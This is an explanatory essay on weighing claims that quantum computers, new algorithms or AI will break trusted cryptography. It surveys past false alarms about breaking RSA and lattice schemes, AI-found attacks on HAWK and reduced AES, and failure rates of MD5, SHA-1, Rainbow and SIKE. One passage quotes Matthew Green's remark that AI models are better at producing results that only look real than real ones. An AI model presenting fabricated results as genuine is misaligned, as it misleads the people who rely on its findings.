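# How seriously to take claims that a new technology will break trusted security

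## What does it mean for a security assumption to fail?

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep messages secret and to show who sent them. It protects bank transfers, software updates, medical records and nearly every visit to a website. Most of that protection depends on security assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that some calculation, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, would take any attacker too long to finish. From time to time somebody announces that a quantum computer, a new algorithm or an AI system will make one of these assumptions false. Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, recounts the latest alarm, in December 2026, when US authorities pressed for a faster change of encryption methods after AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about some cryptography in use. How much such an announcement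 matters depends on what has failed, and people use "broken" for very different things.

### Keys, signatures and the problems behind them

For most of history, two people who wanted to write in code had to agree on a secret key beforehand, and the same key encrypted and decrypted the message. Ciphers that work this way are called symmetric. They still encrypt most data today, and the most common is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). But a shopper and an online shop that have had no earlier contact can't safely agree on a key with a symmetric cipher alone.

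Public-key encryption solves that. The shop creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. In practice, a browser uses the public key to set up a shared secret, then switches to a symmetric cipher for everything else. Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can compute a document's tag, but anybody can check it with the public key. If the encryption fails, an eavesdropper can read the traffic, and if the signatures fail, an impostor can pass off a malicious software update as genuine.

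Every such scheme needs an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. RSA, which dates from the late 1970s, uses multiplication. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that RSA was the only public-key algorithm available when the commercial internet began in 1994, and that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer and more efficient family with shorter keys, replaces multiplication with hopping between points on a curve. A computer can quickly work out where a given number of hops leads, but recovering the number of hops from the end point seems to be very slow.

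A large enough quantum computer would defeat both, so researchers have developed post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. The leading family uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems hard even for a quantum computer. Another important family uses hash functions, which scramble a file of any length into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. Hash functions are enough to build signatures but not, as far as anyone knows, practical public-key encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first post-quantum standards in 2024. It chose lattices for encryption and for its main signature method, and Executive Gov reported that NIST kept a hash-based signature as a backup in case the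 lattice one proves vulnerable.

### Security as a conjecture

Keeping a backup makes sense because nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. For many public-key schemes, Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, cryptographers can prove only that a fast attack would also provide a fast way to solve a specific mathematical problem. For RSA, even that link is incomplete. Bellovin writes that RSA "probably" rests on factoring, since nobody has shown that an attacker must factor the number to read the message.

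In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He wrote that there is no theoretical reason why factoring should be intractable, and that confidence in its difficulty comes from "our ignorance of any good method" after twenty years of intense research. The known algorithms had improved greatly over those twenty years, and he saw no reason to expect the improvement to stop.

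Years of failed attacks are evidence that a security assumption holds, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried and how hard. For the post-quantum standards, NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* describes seven years of public analysis, which exposed weaknesses in some candidates, and three decades of research on the underlying problems. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that too few people have ever worked on these problems, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The size of the field partly supports his view. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that the field's main archive received around 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred in any one post-quantum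 specialty. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, holds that confidence should rest on surviving scrutiny and not on the mere absence of attacks. This is right, though surviving scrutiny is still an absence of attacks, one that counts for more when people have worked harder to find them.

Aaronson (2026) states in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography based on hard problems. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Breaking a code belongs to NP because anyone can test a guessed message by encrypting it and comparing the result. If P equals NP, attackers can therefore break all such codes efficiently, but they may still be able to do so if P differs from NP.

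P ≠ NP means only that *some* cases of some problem are hard, but a cryptosystem picks its keys at random and needs nearly all of them to be hard to break. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and a proof of P ≠ NP would eliminate just one, Algorithmica. In Heuristica, hard cases exist, but finding one is intractable, so nobody can build a cryptosystem from them. In Pessiland, hard cases are easy to find, but nobody can generate one together with its solution, which the legitimate user of a cryptosystem needs. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. They give symmetric ciphers and signatures, but two strangers still cannot agree on a secret in public. Public-key encryption exists only in Cryptomania. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* calls it "a long-standing open question" whether P ≠ NP would yield even one-way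 functions.

Yuval Ishai of the Technion said in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) that most cryptographers believe the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, though he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, followed in November 2026, and Aaronson counts it as a step toward proving P ≠ NP. But theorems of this type concern how difficulty grows as numbers get larger. Somebody with a key of one fixed size needs to know whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as feasible, a question Impagliazzo deliberately set aside.

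Some security assumptions are more vulnerable than others. Symmetric ciphers and hash functions are deliberately irregular and can be built in many ways, so it would be surprising if one trick broke them all. Public-key schemes need a tidy mathematical structure that is easy to reverse only with a secret, and people have found only a handful. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier observes that "absolutely no theory" limits how powerful the mathematical tricks against public-key schemes can be.

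### What "broken" means

The designer of a cipher claims that defeating it will take a certain amount of computation. A scheme with 128 bits of security, for example, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. Schneier (2026) notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it turns out weaker than expected, whether or not working systems are exposed. Most other people take "broken" to mean that something they rely on, such as their bank account, is at risk.

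A theoretical break is an attack that needs fewer resources than the design was meant to require, but still more than any attacker has. A practical break is an attack that someone can carry out against systems in use. A practical break harms users only when someone uses it to read or forge something that its owner cares about.

An attack can weaken a cryptographic scheme without harming any users, as two results from the AI company Anthropic show. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES. The HAWK attack is more serious, even though AES is used everywhere. AES scrambles its input in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, and the attack applies to a 7-round version, where it improves modestly on work from 2013. According to Green, it would still need 2⁸⁹ cipher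 operations, roughly 600 trillion trillion, and the victim would have to agree to encrypt an even larger number of messages. The HAWK attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, which means that an attacker's work shrinks to about its square root. Larger keys would repair that, but they would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Green thinks HAWK has very likely lost its chance of becoming a standard, but no users were affected because nobody had deployed it.

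A break can stay theoretical because it needs too much data or too large a machine, as well as too much computing time. In his older essay, Schneier mentions an attack on DES, an earlier standard cipher, that needs 70 terabytes of known text encrypted under the key the attacker wants. For the lattice result that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026, the obstacle is the machine. Goldwasser writes that the attack would need quantum resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. Her company sells encryption products, so she has some interest in reassuring people, but Bellovin agrees with her and says the attacker would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

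### From a claim to harm

Suppose somebody announces a faster attack on a widely used scheme. Five things must be true before users are harmed. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

1. The result is correct: 0.9.
2. It applies to the key sizes that people have deployed, and not only to a weakened version: 0.3.
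3. Somebody can afford to run it: 0.3.
4. An adversary has it: 0.5.
5. Defenders have not yet moved to something else: 0.8.

The product of the five probabilities is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0324, or about 3 percent. So an expert can, without contradiction, be 90 percent sure that the mathematics is right and still think harm unlikely. A headline that reports only the 90 percent leaves out the other four steps.

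Real cases get stuck at different steps. Correctness is easy to check when the attack runs. Anthropic's HAWK code finished in a few hours against a deliberately weakened challenge version, and anybody could test whether it had recovered the key. An attack that exists only on paper, like the one on reduced AES, needs expert readers, and Green warns that AI models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. An attack that takes little computing can still be harmless. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, but NIST was still evaluating SIKE at the time. The fifth step is less reassuring than one might expect, since new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to work their way into systems, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers.

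The steps are correlated, since an attack that is cheap enough to run is also one that more adversaries will bother to acquire. Estimating each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will usually make the combined probability too low. The 3 percent figure also applies to only one claim, so it is little guide to the chance that at least one of many claims leads to harm.

An adversary can also get round the fifth step by recording encrypted traffic today and reading it once an attack exists. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies are widely believed to be doing this already, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at NIST, explains that data therefore faces the future risk from the moment somebody sends or stores it. A later migration, the replacement of the cryptography in working systems with another kind, protects only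 messages sent afterwards. For a message already recorded, the fifth probability is 1. The third and fourth rise as well, because the adversary can wait to afford the attack for as long as the secret still matters. If a medical record must stay private for thirty years and the attack arrives in fifteen, the record is exposed for half of that time.

Bellovin says that the US National Security Agency has some secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but he does not much care who reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. Delay matters less for signatures, because a forger in 2045 cannot go back and log in to a bank account in 2026.

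### Where an advance could come from

Peter Shor published an algorithm in 1994 for breaking some cryptography with a quantum computer, but no one has built a computer capable of doing it. Regenscheid describes present quantum computers as much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography, and says that nobody knows how close a dangerous one is.

New mathematics is the reverse case, because the machines already exist in every data center and the attacker lacks the idea. A good enough idea could arrive without warning. It could also break the lattice schemes that people are adopting because quantum computers seem unable to break them.

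AI that finds new mathematics would also produce an idea, but it changes how much searching gets done. Green was struck that the HAWK attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics; it extended well-known tools that were, as he puts it, lying around. If such attacks were there to find, the failure of a few hundred specialists to find them was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. AI Frontiers adds that cryptanalysis suits the way laboratories train their models, because an attack either recovers the key or does not. Green doubts that extra hours of machine effort will do much against symmetric ciphers, and expects more progress against public-key schemes. He also sees an upside, since new public-key methods are still being chosen and it is better to learn of their weaknesses now.

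### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

The invented probabilities above need to be replaced with better estimates, which usually start from past cases. A base rate is how often claims or events of a given kind have turned out true or have happened, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Aaronson says he has to take rumors about AI laboratories and cryptography seriously because so many earlier rumors of mathematical breakthroughs at those laboratories proved correct. His reference class is rumors about the laboratories' mathematics. Somebody who used all public announcements of broken encryption would start from a different base rate, and neither choice is plainly wrong. A broad class has more cases than a narrow one, but they resemble the new case less, and many date from a time when only humans were looking for ways to break encryption.

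Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 3 in every 100 claims to which she assigns 3 percent will come true. Checking this takes many cases. Suppose she gives 3 percent to each of twenty unrelated claims and none comes true. The chance of that is about 54 percent if 3 percent is correct, but still about 12 percent if the true figure is 10 percent.

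## How often have announcements of broken cryptography been wrong?

One way to judge a new alarm is to look at earlier ones. Since 2013, at least seven have caused enough of a stir for cryptographers to respond publicly, and none has led to a known attack on keys in use. This record doesn't establish a base rate of zero, because one of the seven was a warning rather than a claim, another would have been a major discovery if not for an error in one step, and all seven are on the list partly because they came to nothing.

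### The warning of 2013

On 1 August 2013, at the Black Hat security conference, Alex Stamos, Tom Ritter, Thomas Ptacek and Javed Samuel told their audience to prepare for a "cryptopocalypse", the day when RSA stops working. Earlier that year, Antoine Joux and other mathematicians had made rapid progress on the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies Diffie–Hellman, an older way for two strangers to agree on a key. Progress on that problem has often led to progress on factoring, which RSA depends on. The speakers advised adopting elliptic curves at once and building software in which one algorithm can quickly replace another (Bright, 2013, *Crypto experts issue a call to arms to avert the cryptopocalypse*).

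The speakers never said that anyone had broken RSA. Three weeks before the talk, Stamos said in Dark Reading's *Preparing for Possible Future Crypto Attacks* (2013), "We are not predicting that this will happen". After the talk, MIT Technology Review quoted him as seeing "a small but definite chance" that RSA would be unusable for encryption in four to five years (reprinted by beSpacific).

This claim could be answered without an experiment. Joux's methods worked only in certain number systems, and on 10 August Colin Percival (2013), in *The Factoring Cryptopocalypse*, pointed out that specialists had distrusted those systems for more than a decade. He wrote that he would start to worry at any hint that the work extended to the prime fields that most real systems use. Nine days later Schneier (2013), in *The Cryptopocalypse*, saw no reason to expect that it would. Green (2013), in *Is cryptopocalypse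 nigh*, knew of some research software that the results had made unsafe, but nothing in deployment. He still agreed with the advice about elliptic curves because their keys are shorter.

RSA is still in use, but five years without a disaster do not refute a forecast that gave one a small chance. One of the group's forecasts was specific enough to check. In *The Factoring Dead*, a white paper from March 2014, Samuel thought it likely that somebody would factor a 1,024-bit RSA number "within the next couple of years". (Each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the number's possible size.) A page later, he estimated that this was more than five years away with known techniques. According to HSToday's *No, Chinese Did Not Crack RSA With Quantum (Yet)*, the largest RSA number publicly factored by 2020 had only 829 bits, so the longer estimate was the better one.

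### Schnorr's paper and its quantum sequel

In March 2021 Claus Peter Schnorr, an eminent German cryptographer, posted a paper on factoring whose abstract ended "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem". According to *This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem*, a running log of the affair, some readers suspected a fake until people in the industry confirmed that Schnorr had written it. Schneier (2021), in *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, replied on 5 March that the method was at best an improvement in factoring, and he wasn't sure of even that. The sentence disappeared from the abstract within about a week but returned in July, with the spelling fixed, in a version marked "corrected".

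*Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (Schnorr, 2021) claims to factor a 400-bit number in 4.2 billion arithmetic operations and an 800-bit number in 84 billion. An ordinary laptop performs billions of operations a second, so the larger number should take about a minute. A method that fast would be easy to demonstrate, and people had been asking for a proof of concept since March.

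Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at the CWI research institute in Amsterdam, wrote a short program to test the idea. The method must collect many partial results before it can factor anything, so Ducas counted how often a trial produced one. His notes, which ccorn reproduces in *SchnorrGate*, give the counts for 1,000 trials at each size. He got 353 at 10 bits, 65 at 20 bits and none at 40 bits, and again none at 400 bits with Schnorr's own settings. Ducas acknowledged that his code might contain mistakes, but the result agreed with other people's calculations. He also noted that Schnorr had made much the same claim at a conference in 2009 and had never published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

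In his May talk *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, Ducas (2021) called the underlying idea, which dates from 1991, "deep and brilliant" but added that it doesn't seem to work. The idea had already proved useful outside factoring. In 1998, for example, Miklós Ajtai used it to prove that finding the shortest vector in a lattice is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

In December 2022, Yan and colleagues, a Chinese team, proposed running one step of the same method on a quantum processor. They estimated that 372 qubits, the basic elements of a quantum computer, would be enough to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. The standard estimate was 20 million, and IBM had just announced a machine with 433. Hudson Institute's *Did China Break Quantum Barrier* concluded that, if the claims were true, a code-breaking machine was close, though it also reported many doubts. The largest number the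 team had factored was 261,980,999,226,229, a 48-bit number that a laptop can factor by trial division in under a second.

Some experts hesitated. Schneier (2023) wrote about the paper in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* on 3 January and then added corrections, telling readers on 7 January that there was no need to panic and on 12 January that Peter Shor had suspicions. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, thought Schneier had taken the paper "surprisingly seriously". Aaronson (2023) replied on 4 January in *Archive for January, 2023* with a three-word review ("No. Just No.") and pointed out that Yan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the quantum speedup is "unclear".

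The full refutation took longer. In March 2023, Grebnev, Gavreev and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm* that Yan's team had not worked out how much the computation in the non-quantum part grows with the size of the number, a gap inherited from Schnorr. In July, two Google researchers, Khattar and Yosri, described their own test in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*. They programmed the whole method but replaced its quantum step with an exhaustive search, which gives the best answer any quantum computer could give at that step. This version factored random numbers of 63 and 70 bits, sizes at which the method failed with Yan's own quantum step, but it failed at 80 bits and at every larger size they tried. Even a perfect quantum computer therefore could not have fixed the method, because the flaw was in the part borrowed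 from Schnorr. They published their code so that others could test similar ideas.

### A phone, an annealer and the number 1,363

Ed Gerck, who runs a small research company in California, announced on LinkedIn in autumn 2023 that he had broken RSA-2048. D P (2023), in *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?*, copied the announcement to NIST's post-quantum forum on 2 November. Gerck said he had done his quantum computing on a commercial phone or a Linux desktop for less than $1,000. Gutmann (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, dismissed the claim on 3 November because of that detail alone.

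AskWoody's *Researcher Claims to Crack RSA-2048 With Quantum Computer* excerpted a news report in which an academic named Woodward raised a different objection, that no existing quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm on such a key. This is true, but Gerck said he had another method. On 5 November, Hallam-Baker (2023) made a better argument in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*. Anyone who can break RSA can publish a factor of one of the RSA challenge numbers, a public list from the 1990s, and Gerck had not done so. Others can check such a factor without knowing the method used to find it, but the episode left nothing that anyone could examine.

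The D-Wave alarm of October 2024 began with a paper published that May in a Chinese computing journal. A team under Wang Chao at Shanghai University had correctly factored a 22-bit number using a quantum annealer, a specialized machine from the company D-Wave. A 22-bit number is smaller than 4.2 million, and someone with a pocket calculator could factor it in at most 309 divisions. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the paper for five months. Then a news article titled "China breaks RSA encryption with a quantum computer" appeared, and others copied it. Corrections followed within days, including Hemmadi (2024), *No, Chinese scientists didn't use a quantum computer to break encryption*, on 18 October, and Schneier (2024), *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, on 22 October. Experts consulted for TechTarget's *Experts slam Chinese research on quantum encryption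 attack* thought the Shanghai researchers had overstated their case too.

The "JVG algorithm", named after its inventors, appeared in March 2026, and popular articles reported that it would break RSA-2048 with 5,000 qubits. Aaronson (2026), in *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, explained that the inventors had moved a calculation from the quantum computer to an ordinary one, where it would take exponentially long. The saving therefore appears only for tiny numbers. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Possible New Result in Quantum Factorization*, gave the largest number factored in the JVG paper as 1,363 (29 × 47).

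### Chen's eight days

Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* on 10 April 2024. The paper described a quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem behind most of the post-quantum schemes that NIST had selected. Chen claimed that the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially, that is, as a fixed power of the problem's size. Every earlier method for the approximate lattice problems his result covered had needed exponential or nearly exponential time. NIST issued its first lattice standards four months later.

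D P (2024), the forum member who had passed on Gerck's claim, asked the same day whether the algorithm was valid and how much risk it posed. For a week, nobody could answer. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the algorithm "an extremely big deal" if correct, though not quite enough to break the main lattice systems. While the question was still open, the cryptographer Nigel Smart worked through the consequences in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, beginning with caveats that included the limits of his own expertise. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, distrusted the speed claims because nobody could run the algorithm, but he was "not surprised at all" that somebody had found an attack, since he thought lattice schemes had received too little study.

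On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. Chen added a note to the abstract the same day, saying that he didn't know how to fix the bug and that the main claim no longer held. He left the rest of the paper in place, and other researchers have gone on studying the quantum states that its earlier steps prepare.

### Marks of a weak claim

| Alarm | Went public | Early rebuttal | Largest number factored |
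|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat talk | 1 August 2013 | 10 August 2013 | none (a warning) |
| Schnorr | March 2021 | 5 March 2021 | no challenge number |
| Yan and colleagues | December 2022 | 4 January 2023 | 48 bits |
| Gerck | by 2 November 2023 | 3 November 2023 | none published |
| Chen | 10 April 2024 | 18 April 2024 | none (no machine can run it) |
| Shanghai and D-Wave | headlines in October 2024 | 18 October 2024 | 22 bits |
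| JVG | early 2026 | 7 March 2026 | 11 bits |

The most common weakness is testing only on small numbers. Yan's method factored a 48-bit number but failed at 63 bits, the next size that Khattar and Yosri tried. Even with a perfect quantum step, it failed at 80 bits. Yan's team stopped at 48 bits, too early to see these failures. Ducas's counts show how steeply a method's performance can fall over a modest range of sizes. The quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney, commenting on Aaronson's post about JVG, said that bad factoring papers commonly fit a curve to results at tiny sizes and extend it to real keys.

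The numbers may also be easy to factor. Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, quotes a paper that criticizes experimenters for picking numbers whose two factors are very close together, which key-generation software rules out. Aaronson recounts in *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys* that the company Zapata announced a quantum factoring record in 2019 with the number 1,099,551,473,989, which is the product of 1,048,589 and 1,048,601. Trying odd numbers downward from its square root finds a factor on the third attempt.

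A serious claim also needs an argument about scale, because the danger depends on whether the method works at 2,048 bits. Grebnev and colleagues found no such argument in Yan's paper. In the JVG paper, the most computationally demanding step had moved outside the part the inventors measured. It helps to ask how much computing the whole method takes, including the ordinary computing before and after the quantum step, because a qubit count leaves that out.

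Asking for the factors of a challenge number is the most useful test for an outsider. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, and publishing it reveals nothing about the method. Someone who says he can break RSA today on a cheap machine but doesn't publish the factors has passed up an easy way to prove it. The test is fair only when the claim is that the attack already runs. Shor's algorithm would fail it because no large enough quantum computer exists, and so would any algorithm of the kind Chen proposed.

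Credentials and venues are poor guides to whether a claim is right. Schnorr had one of the best reputations in cryptography. The Shanghai paper appeared in a journal, and both Schnorr and Chen posted to the archive that cryptographers normally use. Aaronson held the JVG paper's appearance on a little-known preprint site against it, but a commenter replied that some pure mathematicians are looking for alternatives to the usual archive, so the next real result may appear somewhere unusual. In 2019 even Nature published a paper on an unconventional computer that factored numbers up to 945, along with a commentary suggesting that the approach, "if improved, could threaten data encryption". In *From quantum supremacy to classical fallacy*, Aaronson treated the episode as another case of hype.

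Chen's paper shows none of these weaknesses. He set out an argument for problems of every size, in enough detail that two people could locate the faulty step, and he withdrew the claim the day they did. A reader who checked the paper against the marks on 11 April 2024 would have found no reason to dismiss it, and would have been right to leave the question open. Readers can use the marks to identify claims that don't deserve a week of experts' time, but not to separate correct claims from mistaken ones among the rest.

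The critics take some claims seriously. In early 2026 many people asked Aaronson about a new estimate that about 100,000 physical qubits might be enough to break RSA-2048, far below the earlier 20 million. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, he called it serious work and found the claim "entirely plausible", though he had not verified the details. His scorn for JVG carries more weight because he doesn't dismiss every paper about breaking RSA.

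### Why the list is not a base rate

Six of the seven alarms were claims that somebody had found an attack or knew how to build one, and all six failed. Even if they were a random sample, six cases would be weak evidence of how often such claims are true. If one in ten were true, six in a row would still be false 53 percent of the time, and if one in three were true, about 9 percent of the time. The six aren't independent either, since Yan's paper fails for the same reason as Schnorr's.

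The well-known announcements are far from a random sample. A claim becomes famous because its author is eminent, the press picks it up, or a critic loses patience. Aaronson writes that it is often merciful to let a paper as bad as the JVG one "die in obscurity". He made an exception because people kept writing to him and he thought its promoters didn't care what was true. An unknown number of equally bad claims never got an answer, and counting them would raise the share of false announcements.

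Counting other omitted announcements would lower the share that were wrong. Lists of false alarms leave out correct attacks, such as the 2022 attack on SIKE and the 2026 attack on HAWK. Most years also bring many papers that make some cipher slightly easier to attack, and many of these are presumably correct. As far as the published discussion shows, nobody has counted all of these announcements, so the overall error rate is unknown. It may be close to 100 percent for posts claiming that a home computer has broken RSA, but it is surely much lower for detailed attack papers by specialists.

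Some announcements are hard to classify as right or wrong. In 2007 an international team factored a 307-digit number, and Ornes warned in Discover that internet security might be close to failing (*38. Math Advance Threatens Computer Security*). The factoring was correct, but the alarm was premature because the number had a special form that made it easier to factor than an RSA key of the same length. Whether this counts as a false announcement depends on whether one is judging the mathematicians' result or the magazine's account of it, and the D-Wave case raises the same difficulty. Claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the November 2026 rumour that AI had broken RSA, cannot be classified either way.

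The record covers only past claims, so it may not predict future ones. Commenting on Gerck's claim in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, Garret (2023) agreed with the sceptics but added that experts had recently thought the current abilities of AI were decades away. This is a fair caution, though it doesn't support Gerck's claim.

The list also has a more basic limit, which is that the six most notorious mistaken announcements can't show how often announcements are wrong. If 200 people announced a break over a decade and 20 of them were right, the list would look the same as if all 200 had been wrong. It would also look the same if trusted systems were failing every year without any prior announcement. To learn how often trusted systems fail, one has to start with the systems people relied on and count how many were broken.

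## How often has trusted cryptography failed, and with how much warning?

Ten algorithms have provided most of the protection for web traffic since the mid-1990s. Four are ciphers (DES, triple DES, RC4 and AES), three are hash functions (MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2), and three are public-key methods (RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves). Four of the ten have been broken in practice. Critics had said from the start that DES's key was too short, and a purpose-built machine broke it in 1998. MD5 was broken in 2004, RC4 by 2015 and SHA-1 in 2017.

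The ten algorithms have a combined 294 years of service, counting each from the year it became public until it was broken, or until 2026 if it is still unbroken. Four breaks in that time is a rate of about 1.4 percent per algorithm per year. If that rate stays steady, an algorithm has about a one-in-three chance of being broken within thirty years. The estimate is rough because triple DES could reasonably be counted as a fifth break, which would raise the rate to 1.7 percent, and because attacks kept secret can't be counted.

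All four breaks hit ciphers and hash functions, which account for 155 of the 294 years. The public-key methods account for the other 139 and have had no practical break at the key lengths that experts recommended at the time. One would expect the reverse, because public-key methods depend on a few tidy mathematical structures. Age is part of the explanation, since the four designs that failed all date from before 1996, and neither AES nor SHA-2, both from 2001, has had a practical break. Luck may also be part of it. Even if the true rate for public-key methods were 1 percent a year, there would be about a one in four chance of no break in 139 years. The three public-key methods also aren't independent, because progress against one has often helped against another.

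### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function fails when somebody finds a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on one file is also valid for the other.

Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. Researchers pointed out weaknesses in 1993, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a worse one in its core, after which specialists began to advise against using MD5 in new signature systems. Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented the first full collision in 2004. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, published on 30 December, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) announced that they had used collisions to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for which public key belongs to which website. Every common browser trusted the forgery, so the researchers could have impersonated any bank or shop online.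 They withheld the critical details until the following March to give certificate authorities time to stop using MD5.

Certificate authorities had already had time to stop using MD5, since a theoretical version of the attack had been public since 2007, as Sotirov and colleagues noted. Yet *MD5 considered harmful today* identified six authorities still using it in 2008, according to a mailing-list summary by Finney (2008). Of the 30,000 certificates the researchers collected, about 9,000 relied on MD5, and a single company had issued 97 percent of those.

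The known harm came from Flame, espionage software that investigators found in May 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. It carried a forged certificate that let it pass as a Microsoft update. The forgery was possible because one Microsoft licensing service still used MD5. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, examined the certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack.

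The first collision came eight years after Dobbertin's warning, the public demonstration of a forged certificate four years after that, and the discovery of Flame another three and a half years later. About sixteen years passed between serious doubt and discovered harm. But Flame's own forged certificate appears to date from February 2010, little more than a year after the demonstration, so the warning came about fourteen years before the forgery, which then went undetected for about two years.

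SHA-1 followed a similar path more slowly. NIST proposed it in 1995, and in 2005 Wang and two colleagues described a way to find collisions with about 2⁶⁹ operations instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. In 2008 Sotirov and colleagues reported that experts thought SHA-1 would probably follow MD5 "before long". NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011. In 2015 *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported a collision in SHA-1's internal component after ten days of computing on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). In February 2017 *The first collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, reported the first public collision for the whole function.

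That was twelve years after the theoretical break, yet SHA-1 was still widely used to sign documents and website certificates. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* gives a main reason: for eleven years an actual collision had seemed too expensive to find, so companies were reluctant to pay for a replacement. According to a poster from Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, finding a SHA-1 collision takes 110 GPUs running for a year, a brute-force search would take 12 million, and an MD5 collision takes a smartphone 30 seconds. No attack on SHA-1 comparable to Flame has become public. The best-known damage was accidental. Developers of the WebKit browser engine jammed their own code archive when they added the two colliding files to it as a test.

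In both cases, people who dismissed the theoretical break as impractical were right at the time, but it became practical within about a decade. Not every theoretical break does. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published an attack on full AES that needs about a quarter as many operations as trying every key, and fifteen years later it is still useless in practice. One difference is how close each attack was to being practical when it was published. The AES attack needs about 2¹²⁶ operations, which is far out of reach. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 needed 2⁶⁹, which was already near what a rich organization could afford, so later improvements and cheaper hardware only had to close a small gap.

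### Rainbow, SIKE and the NIST competition

Two post-quantum candidates failed much faster in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's competition. In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break its smallest proposed version in a weekend. SIKE, an encryption scheme whose central idea dates from 2011, reached the competition's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted their attack on it on 30 July.

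Rainbow and SIKE had both been under public review in NIST's competition for more than four years. There was some warning for Rainbow, because Beullens published an attack in late 2020, about sixteen months before the break, that reduced its security below the level NIST required. There was almost none for SIKE. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that some unusual variants were weak, but his results did not apply to SIKE itself, and its estimated security had hardly changed in a decade. The attack that broke it used a theorem from 1997. Anybody with the right background could have noticed the connection earlier, so the years without an attack mainly showed that few such people were looking.

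Neither failure harmed ordinary users, because both schemes were still candidates. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) helps to show how typical they were by counting how many of the 69 submissions that NIST accepted for the first round in December 2017 were later broken. Its author, Daniel J. Bernstein, is a cryptographer who helped to design several of the competing schemes and has often criticized NIST. He counted a submission as broken if somebody had since found an attack that put it below the minimum security NIST had asked for.

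| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

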